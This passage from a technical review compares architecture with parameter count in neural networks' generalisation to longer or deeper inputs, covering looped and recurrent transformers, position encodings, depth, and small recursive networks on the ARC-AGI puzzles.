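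The transformer's low scores on those two are not purely a failure to generalise, because it also did badly on ordinary prompts that broke no rule. On these it followed the rule about even numbers in only 39% and 16% of cases, although it predicted held-out strings about as well as the LSTM did. The ranking also depends on how the next token is chosen. The transformer did best on most languages when the models always took the most probable token, but the LSTM did best when they sampled the next token from their predicted probabilities.

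### Adding recurrence to a transformer

If transformers fail at parity because they lack a state that passes from token to token, adding one should help. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model that has eight layers in two groups. The first group processes all tokens in parallel, as in an ordinary transformer. The second processes them in order, combining each token with the group's final output for the previous token. The computation path therefore grows with string length, although each token still passes through only eight layers.

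The researchers compared an ordinary eight-layer transformer with five ways of dividing the layers. For parity, they trained the models on 3 to 40 bits. The second task was to track the order of five items through a series of swaps, with 32 swaps in training. The table gives accuracy at 256 bits or swaps, averaged over three seeds. Guessing scores 50% on parity and 0.8% on swaps.

| Parallel + recurrent layers | Parameters | Parity | Swaps |
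|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 28.7 million | 66.8 | 97.3 |
| 5 + 3 | 28.2 million | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| 6 + 2 | 27.7 million | 84.1 | 78.9 |
| 7 + 1 | 27.2 million | 100.0 | near chance |
| 8 + 0 | 26.1 million | 68.9 | near chance |
| Ordinary transformer | 25.3 million | 50.1 | 0.9 |

The model with no recurrent layers (8 + 0) still combines each token with the previous output, which is why it can beat chance on parity.

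The recurrent models have up to 14% more parameters, but this is very unlikely to explain their advantage. Removing the connection from one token to the next, which holds only about 3% of the parameters, reduced accuracy to about chance on both tasks at a length of 64 bits or operations. Doubling an ordinary transformer's depth to 16 layers did not help. It scored 49.4% on parity at 256 bits in a separate run with one seed.

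Theory also gives a reason to expect the transformer to fail on swaps. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track such permutations at every length, unless two classes of computational problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same. The proof does not cover parity, where the difficulty seems to be learning the rule.

Recurrence was not enough for every task. When each operation could rearrange all five items in any way instead of swapping two, every model stayed near chance even at the training length. After training on addition with at most eight digits, all the models predicted 15% to 17% of the answer tokens correctly on 32-digit addition, and the ordinary transformer was slightly ahead. The recurrent layers also slow training because they must process tokens in order. In a timing test, removing the recurrence made each training step more than four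 times as fast.

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared architecture and size more directly. Models were trained to track five items through 2 to 10 swaps, then tested on more swaps. Some models had ordinary separate layers, and others were looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times to the whole input, here once for every swap. The table gives the percentage of strings for which each model placed all five items correctly. The numbers of weights are estimated from the number and width of the layers.

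| Model | Weights in layers | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 looped layer, width 128 | 0.2 million | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| 7 separate layers, width 128 | 1.4 million | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 looped layers, width 256 | 3.1 million | 99.4 | 35.1 |
| 12 separate layers, width 256 | 9.4 million | 38.1 | 0.0 |

The smallest looped model beat an ordinary transformer with almost fifty times as many weights. Size still mattered within the looped architecture, since the larger version did much better on 20 to 40 swaps. All the models were near chance on 40 to 80 swaps.

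The comparison favours the looped models in one way, because the experimenters match the number of loops, and so the amount of computation, to the number of swaps in each problem. The one-layer looped model used about as much computation as the seven-layer transformer on the training lengths, but more on longer strings.

### Changes that help only one task

An architecture that suits parity may not suit other tasks. Each architecture gives a learner an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, studied whether one inductive bias can serve many tasks. They replaced some of the fixed functions inside a transformer with adjustable curves and tuned the curves to one task. They then froze the curves and trained new models from scratch, either on the same task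 or on a different one.

On small algorithmic tasks, the tuned architectures learned much faster than the standard transformer and gave more consistent results across seeds. They also generalised better to longer inputs in a copying task, where models trained on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols had to copy sequences of 16 to 20. The standard transformer failed completely at unseen lengths. ALiBi, a position encoding that weakens attention at greater distances, helped somewhat. Tuning the curves on lengths of up to 15 helped further but did not solve the task.

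Few of these benefits carried over to other algorithmic tasks, except between closely related tasks such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed. Many of the tuned architectures did worse than the standard transformer on tasks they had not been tuned for.

On stories, encyclopedia text and computer code, tuning brought much smaller gains, but these carried over better between datasets. On simple children's stories, next-token accuracy usually rose by around half a point. This fits the small effect of architecture in models pretrained on broad web text. Teney and colleagues note that their experiments are tiny by current standards and that the effects of architecture may vanish with more data.

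### Small models without pretraining

One objection to all these experiments is that the models are tiny and have not been pretrained on language. A large pretrained model might already have learned a general way of keeping track of things.

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned four pretrained LaMDA models on parity with 10 to 21 bits and tested them on up to 40 bits. LaMDA is a family of decoder-only transformers from Google, and the four models had between 244 million and 64 billion parameters. Size had little effect on how well they handled longer strings. The same was true when the models had to work out the final value of a variable in a short program.

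The transformer's failure is therefore not confined to tiny models. The evidence that recurrence helps is much weaker at scale, because the Recurrent Looped Transformer has fewer than 30 million parameters and the tests of Olmo Hybrid's design on inputs longer than the training inputs used four-layer models.

### Position encodings

Another objection is that the results depend on how a model represents positions, not on whether it is a transformer or a recurrent network. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to draw training positions from a much larger range than the strings need, so that high position values are not new at test time. This raised accuracy on longer inputs by 12.0% on average over earlier methods, and by up to 43.5% on some tasks.

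Looped models are also sensitive to position encodings. Jung and colleagues' one-layer model scored 90.6% on 11 to 19 swaps with no position encoding, but 18.0% with a standard one. When the input also described each swap in several tokens instead of one, accuracy fell to 0.3%, although the model was still perfect at the training lengths.

But position encodings cannot be the whole explanation. Delétang and colleagues tried five options, including no encoding, and the transformer failed on parity with all of them. Anil and colleagues used 30-bit strings and varied the number of ones. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones were perfect within that range and no better than chance outside it, even though they had seen every position in training. The researchers suggest that the models count the ones and learn which counts are even, which does not help with counts absent from training.

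This objection weakens any general claim that transformers cannot handle inputs longer than those in training. It does not support the case for parameter count, because a position encoding is part of the architecture and adds few or no parameters.

### Written steps and code

The most important practical objection is that a large model can write out the state after each bit before giving its answer. Every token it writes becomes part of its input, so the text serves as memory and computation grows with the length of the string. This gives an ordinary transformer a form of recurrence without any change to its layers.

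Whether writing out the steps helps with longer problems depends on how the model is adapted. Models that Anil and colleagues fine-tuned to write out the steps still failed on longer problems. Accuracy was much better when the prompt instead included a few worked examples with steps, and it improved with model size. Testing only fine-tuned models would therefore not have shown the benefit of size, as in the experiments on semantic parsing.

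Position encodings also affect length generalisation. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) trained models to solve parity with written steps on 10 to 40 bits and tested them on up to 200. The models did significantly worse on longer strings with other position encodings than with the study's special scheme.

Small errors also add up over many steps. If each step independently has a probability $e$ of recording the wrong parity, the final answer after $n$ steps is right with probability

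$$\frac{1 + (1 - 2e)^n}{2}$$

If a model tracks parity step by step with an independent 1% chance of error at each step, its final answer has a 72% chance of being correct after 40 steps but barely more than 50% after 256. Writing out steps lets a model handle longer strings, but reliable answers on very long strings require an extremely low error rate per step.

Running code avoids this problem. A program for parity is a short loop that applies the two-state update to each bit, so a model that can write the program can get the right answer at any practical length. Recent models write such programs easily, and the best of them solved all 80 of Sharma and Chopra's problems in Python. The limits found in these experiments therefore apply only when a model has to answer without tools or written steps.

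## Reusing layers instead of adding them: looped transformers

A looped transformer reuses its layers, so researchers can vary computation and parameter count separately. In an artificial test of combining facts, a looped model succeeded, while a standard transformer with equal computation and twice as many layer weights scored zero. But looped models can fail on problems deeper than those in training. On ordinary text, sharing weights also makes predictions slightly worse at equal computation.

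### How looping works

A looped transformer has a block of $L$ layers. The block processes all the tokens, and its output goes back in as the input to the same block. If $h^{(r)}$ stands for the tokens' representations after $r$ passes and $f_\theta$ for the block with weights $\theta$, then

$$h^{(r+1)} = f_\theta\left(h^{(r)}\right), \qquad r = 0, \dots, R-1$$

After $R$ passes, the depth is $D = L \times R$, but the model stores the weights of only $L$ layers. The loop runs over depth, not from token to token as in a recurrent network.

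The table compares three models of width 768, using the usual estimate of $12d^2$ weights per layer.

| Model | Layer weights | Layers each token passes through |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, used once | 28 million | 4 |
| 4 layers, looped twice | 28 million | 8 |
| 8 separate layers | 57 million | 8 |

The last two models do the same amount of computation, but the standard one has twice as many layer weights. If the looped model generalises better, neither extra computation nor extra parameters can be the reason. The user can also increase a looped model's depth after training by running the block more times.

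### Combining two facts in one pass

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using prompts that require two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to find that John Lennon performed "Imagine", then that Yoko Ono was his spouse, and answer immediately, without first writing "John Lennon".

Earlier studies found that transformers retrieve the first fact in early layers and the second in later ones. This causes a problem if training has stored the fact about Lennon's spouse only in the early layers, because computation has already passed those layers by the time the model identifies Lennon. In a looped transformer, the second pass uses the same weights as the first, so every stored fact is available again.

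To test this explanation, Kohli and colleagues invented 40,000 facts linking 2,000 entities through 200 relations. They trained models from scratch on all of these facts and on 273,600 two-step combinations of them. A random 5% of the facts never appeared in a combination during training. The OOD test consisted of nearly 2,000 two-step questions built entirely from this 5%, so the models had learned both facts needed for each question but had never had to combine either with another fact.

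The four-layer model without looping scored zero on the held-out questions, and so did the standard eight-layer model, however long it trained. Looping the four layers twice was enough for the model to start answering them correctly. With two loops it took about 7,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to reach its final accuracy, and with four loops about 2,000. Training with four loops also took fewer hours, although each epoch required more computation.

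The model with four loops learned in three stages. It first memorised the training combinations. Much later, it began to answer new combinations of facts that had appeared in other combinations. It began to solve the held-out questions only when it was almost perfect on these new combinations, thousands of epochs after it had memorised the training set. Researchers call such delayed generalisation "grokking". An experimenter who stopped training when training accuracy levelled off would have found no benefit from looping.

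The models' internal representations support the explanation about where facts are stored. Kohli and colleagues applied the output layer to intermediate results to see which entity they encoded. On the held-out questions, the intermediate entity, the equivalent of John Lennon, appeared in the standard eight-layer model only from about the seventh layer, and the correct final answer never appeared. In the looped model, the intermediate entity appeared during the first pass and the answer in a later one.

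This is strong evidence that architecture can matter more than parameter count, but only for a narrow kind of failure. The standard model learned to combine facts that had appeared in other combinations during training, so more varied training data might also solve the problem. Writing out the intermediate answer should also help, since "John Lennon" would then be part of the input and the early layers could look up his spouse. The questions also used one dedicated token for each entity and relation, which removes most of the difficulties of real language.

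### Longer chains and too many loops

Kohli and colleagues used a smaller set of 200 entities and 10 relations to test longer chains of facts. They began training with two-step chains and added the next length whenever a model reached 95% accuracy on new chains of the current length.

In the first version of this test, models trained on chains of up to 40 steps appeared to solve chains of 80, but they were guessing the answer from the last few relations in the question. The researchers therefore rebuilt the data so that each relation linked every entity to a different one, which made the answer depend on the whole chain.

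The table shows how far the models got on the corrected data when they could use extra loops at test time. The models in the last three rows all trained on the same chains, so the difference in reach comes from the loops.

| Loops during training | Longest chain in training | Longest chain solved |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 17 |
| 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 6 | 12 | 14 |
| 8 | 12 | 19 |
| Random, 2 to 8 | 12 | 19 |

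With only as many loops as in training, every model performed poorly on chains longer than those it had trained on. Running more loops than in training helped only models trained with more than four loops.

Standard transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers could learn longer training chains than the four-layer one, but none of them solved chains longer than those in training. The largest had six times as many layer weights as the looped model. Adding parameters to the looped model, by enlarging its block from four layers to six or eight, had no consistent effect on the ratio of the longest chain solved to the longest chain in training.

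Adding more loops eventually harms performance, a problem known as overthinking. As the model keeps looping, the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grows, then shrinks. The peak lead is smaller for longer chains, which limits how long a chain the model can solve with extra loops. Training with a random number of loops slowed the decline. The researchers also devised a rule that ends the looping once the prediction has almost stopped changing and the model is confident in it.

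The success also depended on the initial weights. Kohli and colleagues set some of them to zero so that each block at first passed its input through unchanged. With the usual random initial weights, five runs of the same looped model gave very different results. One was stable but gained nothing from extra loops, another improved with them, and the other three improved to varying degrees but also showed overthinking.

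### Nested expressions

In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) report a much less favourable result for ordinary looped transformers. They trained models to evaluate bracketed expressions such as ((2 + 3) * 4), which has a depth of 2 because one operation sits inside another. They trained the models on depths 1 and 2 and tested them on deeper expressions. For each test expression, they gave the looped models the depth and ran exactly that many loops.

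The table gives percentage accuracy for looped transformers with learned position encodings. In the arithmetic task, the answer is the last digit of the result. ListOps applies operations such as maximum and median to lists of digits.

| Task | Guessing | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| True-or-false logic | 50 | 100 | 55 | 50 | 48 |
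| ListOps | 10 | 98 | 37 | 12 | 7 |

Two other position encodings did not prevent the collapse. The results for arithmetic and ListOps are less certain than those for logic, because only one of five runs per encoding learned the training depths well enough to be included.

The two studies are compatible. Kohli and colleagues' looped models also failed to extend to longer chains when they had mastered only two-step ones, and gained the ability after training on longer chains. Looping lets a network apply one rule many times, but the network must still learn that rule in training, and two depths may be too few for a general-purpose network to do so.

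Ito and colleagues avoided this problem by building much of the rule into the architecture. Their own looped model counts brackets to find the innermost expressions, replaces them with their results and repeats until no brackets remain. It learned from the same two depths and was then perfectly accurate at every depth from 3 to 30, on expressions of up to 41,000 tokens. On each task, nine or ten of the ten runs succeeded. The logic version has 280 parameters and the ListOps version has 4,416. A more flexible recursive network with 521,611 parameters fell from 67% accuracy on ListOps at depth 3 to 17% at depth 10.

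In this case a very small model outperforms much larger ones because its designers already knew the structure of the problem. The design requires input with complete brackets, so it cannot handle ordinary sentences, whose structure a model has to infer.

### The cost of sharing weights on ordinary text

Language models also have to store a lot of information, which could make shared weights a disadvantage. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Loo-P beyond Language*, tested this by pretraining models of equal depth and width on 15.27 billion tokens. The standard model has 20 separate layers. The looped models reach the same depth with two ordinary layers, a block of four layers that runs four times, and two more ordinary layers. Loo-P is a training recipe that adjusts how strongly each pass through the block changes the representations.

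| Model | Parameters | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 separate layers | 191 million | 2.532 |
| Plain looping | 106 million | 2.614 |
| Looping with Loo-P | 106 million | 2.568 |

Loo-P removed more than half of the loss gap between plain looping and separate layers. The remaining gap of 0.036 means that the looped model assigns about 4% less probability to the actual next tokens. It has 45% fewer parameters but needs just as much computation, so the tradeoff is worthwhile if memory is scarce, but not if computation is the main constraint.

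The held-out text came from the same dataset as the training text, so this is not a test of OOD generalisation, where looped models might still do better. Kohli and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Saunshi and others that gives some support to this possibility. After pretraining on 250 billion tokens, looped models were better suited to reasoning than standard models of equal depth, but worse at memorising and at predicting text.

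The disadvantage varies with the kind of data. Xu and colleagues' looped model reconstructed three-dimensional scenes from photographs more accurately than the standard model, with 35% fewer parameters and equal computation in the part of the network that processes the images. They suggest that reusing layers works well when each pass can refine the same result, while predicting text benefits more from layers that do different things. They did not test this explanation directly, and the models for different tasks also differed in architecture, data and training objective.

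Kohli and colleagues say that some larger looped language models, such as Huginn and Ouro, often beat standard models with more parameters on popular benchmarks. However, the looped and standard models may also differ in their training data and methods.

### More layers at a fixed parameter count

Looping a shallow model both adds depth and forces the layers to share weights. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) studied depth without weight sharing in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*. They built decoder-only transformers with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters and varied the number of layers while keeping each total fixed.

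To keep the total fixed, they changed the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every token separately after attention has combined information from several tokens. If $d$ is the model's width and $d_{\text{ff}}$ the width of the feed-forward part, a layer has about

$$2\,d\,d_{\text{ff}} + 4d^2$$

weights. For example, 24 layers with $d = 1{,}024$ and $d_{\text{ff}} = 4{,}096$ have as many weights as 12 layers with the same $d$ and $d_{\text{ff}} = 10{,}240$. The attention part of each layer stays the same.

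All the models trained on about 131 billion tokens of web text. The table shows the depth at which models best predicted held-out text, and how much worse they did with a single layer. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Total parameters | Best number of layers | Perplexity with one layer, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 5 | 1.59 times |
| 134 million | 12 | 1.86 times |
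| 374 million | 24 | 1.99 times |

Most of the gain came from the first few layers. Going from one layer to two helped greatly, and going from two to four helped much less. Very deep models did worse because their feed-forward layers had become narrower than the model itself.

Petty and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on tasks with new combinations of familiar parts. Deeper models generally did better, but accuracy levelled off at four to six layers on COGS and at two to four on GeoQuery, whatever the models' total size. Accuracy also levelled off at two to four layers on a version of COGS with the same sentences but a simpler output format, so the depth a model needs depends partly on the output format. On a fourth task, turning active sentences into passive ones, the effect of depth was more erratic.

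Deeper models also predict ordinary text better, which might have explained their advantage. To check this, the researchers stopped pretraining each deeper model when it predicted text only as well as a shallower one, then fine-tuned it. The deeper models still generalised better on COGS, up to about six layers. They also generalised better than shallower models with equal loss on the ID fine-tuning data. Both checks used single runs, but they suggest that depth itself has some effect on generalisation.

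Greater depth mostly helped with the easier half of the problem, which was using a known word in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence after training only on sentences where it was the subject. Even the deepest models at the largest size failed on new sentence structures, such as more deeply nested clauses. Because all the models were fine-tuned, the experiments may also have missed gains from depth that appear with prompting, as gains from model size did in semantic parsing.

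Petty and colleagues suggest sharing one layer's weights across all layers as another way to hold the parameter count fixed. Models could then be deep without being narrow, and repeating the same operation might suit nested sentences. They did not test this, and Ito and colleagues' results suggest that sharing alone might not be enough.

### Two small recurrent networks on ARC puzzles

Two very small networks outscored some of the largest language models on a puzzle benchmark in 2025. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has about 27 million parameters and the Tiny Recursive Model about 7 million. Neither is a language model. Their developers trained them from scratch on puzzles, with no text, and they can only turn one grid of symbols into another.

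The benchmark is ARC-AGI. Each task has two or three pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern. The solver gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the right output.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) runs two small transformers repeatedly, one updating its state more often than the other. An outer loop feeds the result back in for further improvement. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaces the two transformers with a single two-layer network. This network updates an internal working state six times, then updates its current answer. The outer loop repeats three rounds of these updates up to 16 times.

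The table shows percentage scores from Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison. The "plain transformer" trained on the same puzzles but had no outer loop.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 27 million | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8 | 1.3 |
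| o3-mini (high) | not published | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7 | 16.0 |
| Custom system built on Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 79.6 | 29.4 |

The small networks beat several language models, but the largest models in the table are well ahead of them. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the second version of the benchmark, reports that OpenAI's o3 had also reached 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 by May 2025. The paper treats scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as mostly noise, which leaves little to compare in the last column.

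The comparison is also uneven because the small networks' scores come from a public set of tasks, while the language models' scores come mostly from a hidden one. When the organisation behind the benchmark tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on hidden tasks, the model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly below o3-mini, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

The small networks also train on each puzzle's example grids, whereas a language model gets them in its prompt. Each puzzle has a learned identifier, and at test time the network receives only this identifier and the new input grid, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose examples were not in its training data. For the Tiny Recursive Model, a blank or random identifier reduces accuracy to zero. Because the network has already practised the rule for each test grid, its score is weak evidence of how well it copes with unfamiliar rules.

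A model with few parameters can still use a lot of computation, as *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. With Jolicoeur-Martineau's settings, the two-layer network performs 672 layer passes for one answer. It also solves 1,000 rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered versions of each puzzle and takes the most common answer. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that this voting raises the ARC-AGI-1 score by 10.75 points over a single attempt.

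### What the architecture contributed

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested the first network's components separately. Replacing the two interacting modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, and keeping everything else, lowered the score by only about 5 points. Part of that difference may arise because the original design uses more computation. The pairing of a fast and a slow module, which Wang and colleagues modelled on the brain, therefore explains little of the score.

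The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing one round of improvement instead of none raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled accuracy. Most of the benefit arose during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one still scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one pass.

The outer loop is hard to classify as architecture or training method. It reuses the same weights, like a looped transformer, but it also corrects the network after every pass, so each puzzle provides many training steps. The outer loop also explains why the transformer in the ARC Prize test, which had it, came close to the full model, while Wang and colleagues' plain transformer, which did not, scored only 21%.

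Training data also had a large effect. The developers trained the network on 960 tasks, including the examples from the 400 evaluation tasks. When trained on those 400 alone, it still reached 31%, compared with 41% on the full set. ARC Prize concluded that most of the performance comes from learning the evaluation tasks themselves, with limited transfer from other puzzles.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments on difficult sudoku puzzles are a better test of the effect of size. The networks were trained on 1,000 puzzles and many reshuffled copies of them, then tested on 423,000. The table counts layer passes within one step of the outer loop.

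| Network | Parameters | Layer passes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared network, 2 layers | 5 million | 42 | 87.4 |
| Two separate networks, 2 layers each | 10 million | 42 | 82.4 |
| One shared network, 4 layers | 10 million | 48 | 79.5 |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 24 | 55.0 |

Doubling the parameters reduced accuracy in both comparisons with similar computation. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit because there are so few training puzzles, but has no theory to support this. The result may not apply to language models, which train on vastly more data. The sudoku test puzzles are also the same kind as the training puzzles, so this is evidence about learning from little data rather than OOD generalisation.

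Even among these small networks, the best architecture depended on the task. The sudoku results in the first three rows come from networks that mix information between positions with fixed learned weights instead of attention. Using attention lowered the best sudoku score to 74.7%. On large mazes, however, the network with attention scored 85.3% and the one without it scored zero. On ARC-AGI-1, the network with attention scored 15 points higher.

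The Tiny Recursive Model won first place in the 2025 paper awards, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports, but its scores are no longer near the top. On ARC-AGI-1, where an average online worker solves 77% of the public evaluation tasks, the best systems were close to human performance by March 2026, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Scores were lower on ARC-AGI-2 and only 13% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version. Stronger models have come out since, so current scores are probably higher. The survey attributes the rise on ARC-AGI-1 to a shift from scaling up pretraining to using more computation at test time, which both large language models and these tiny networks do.
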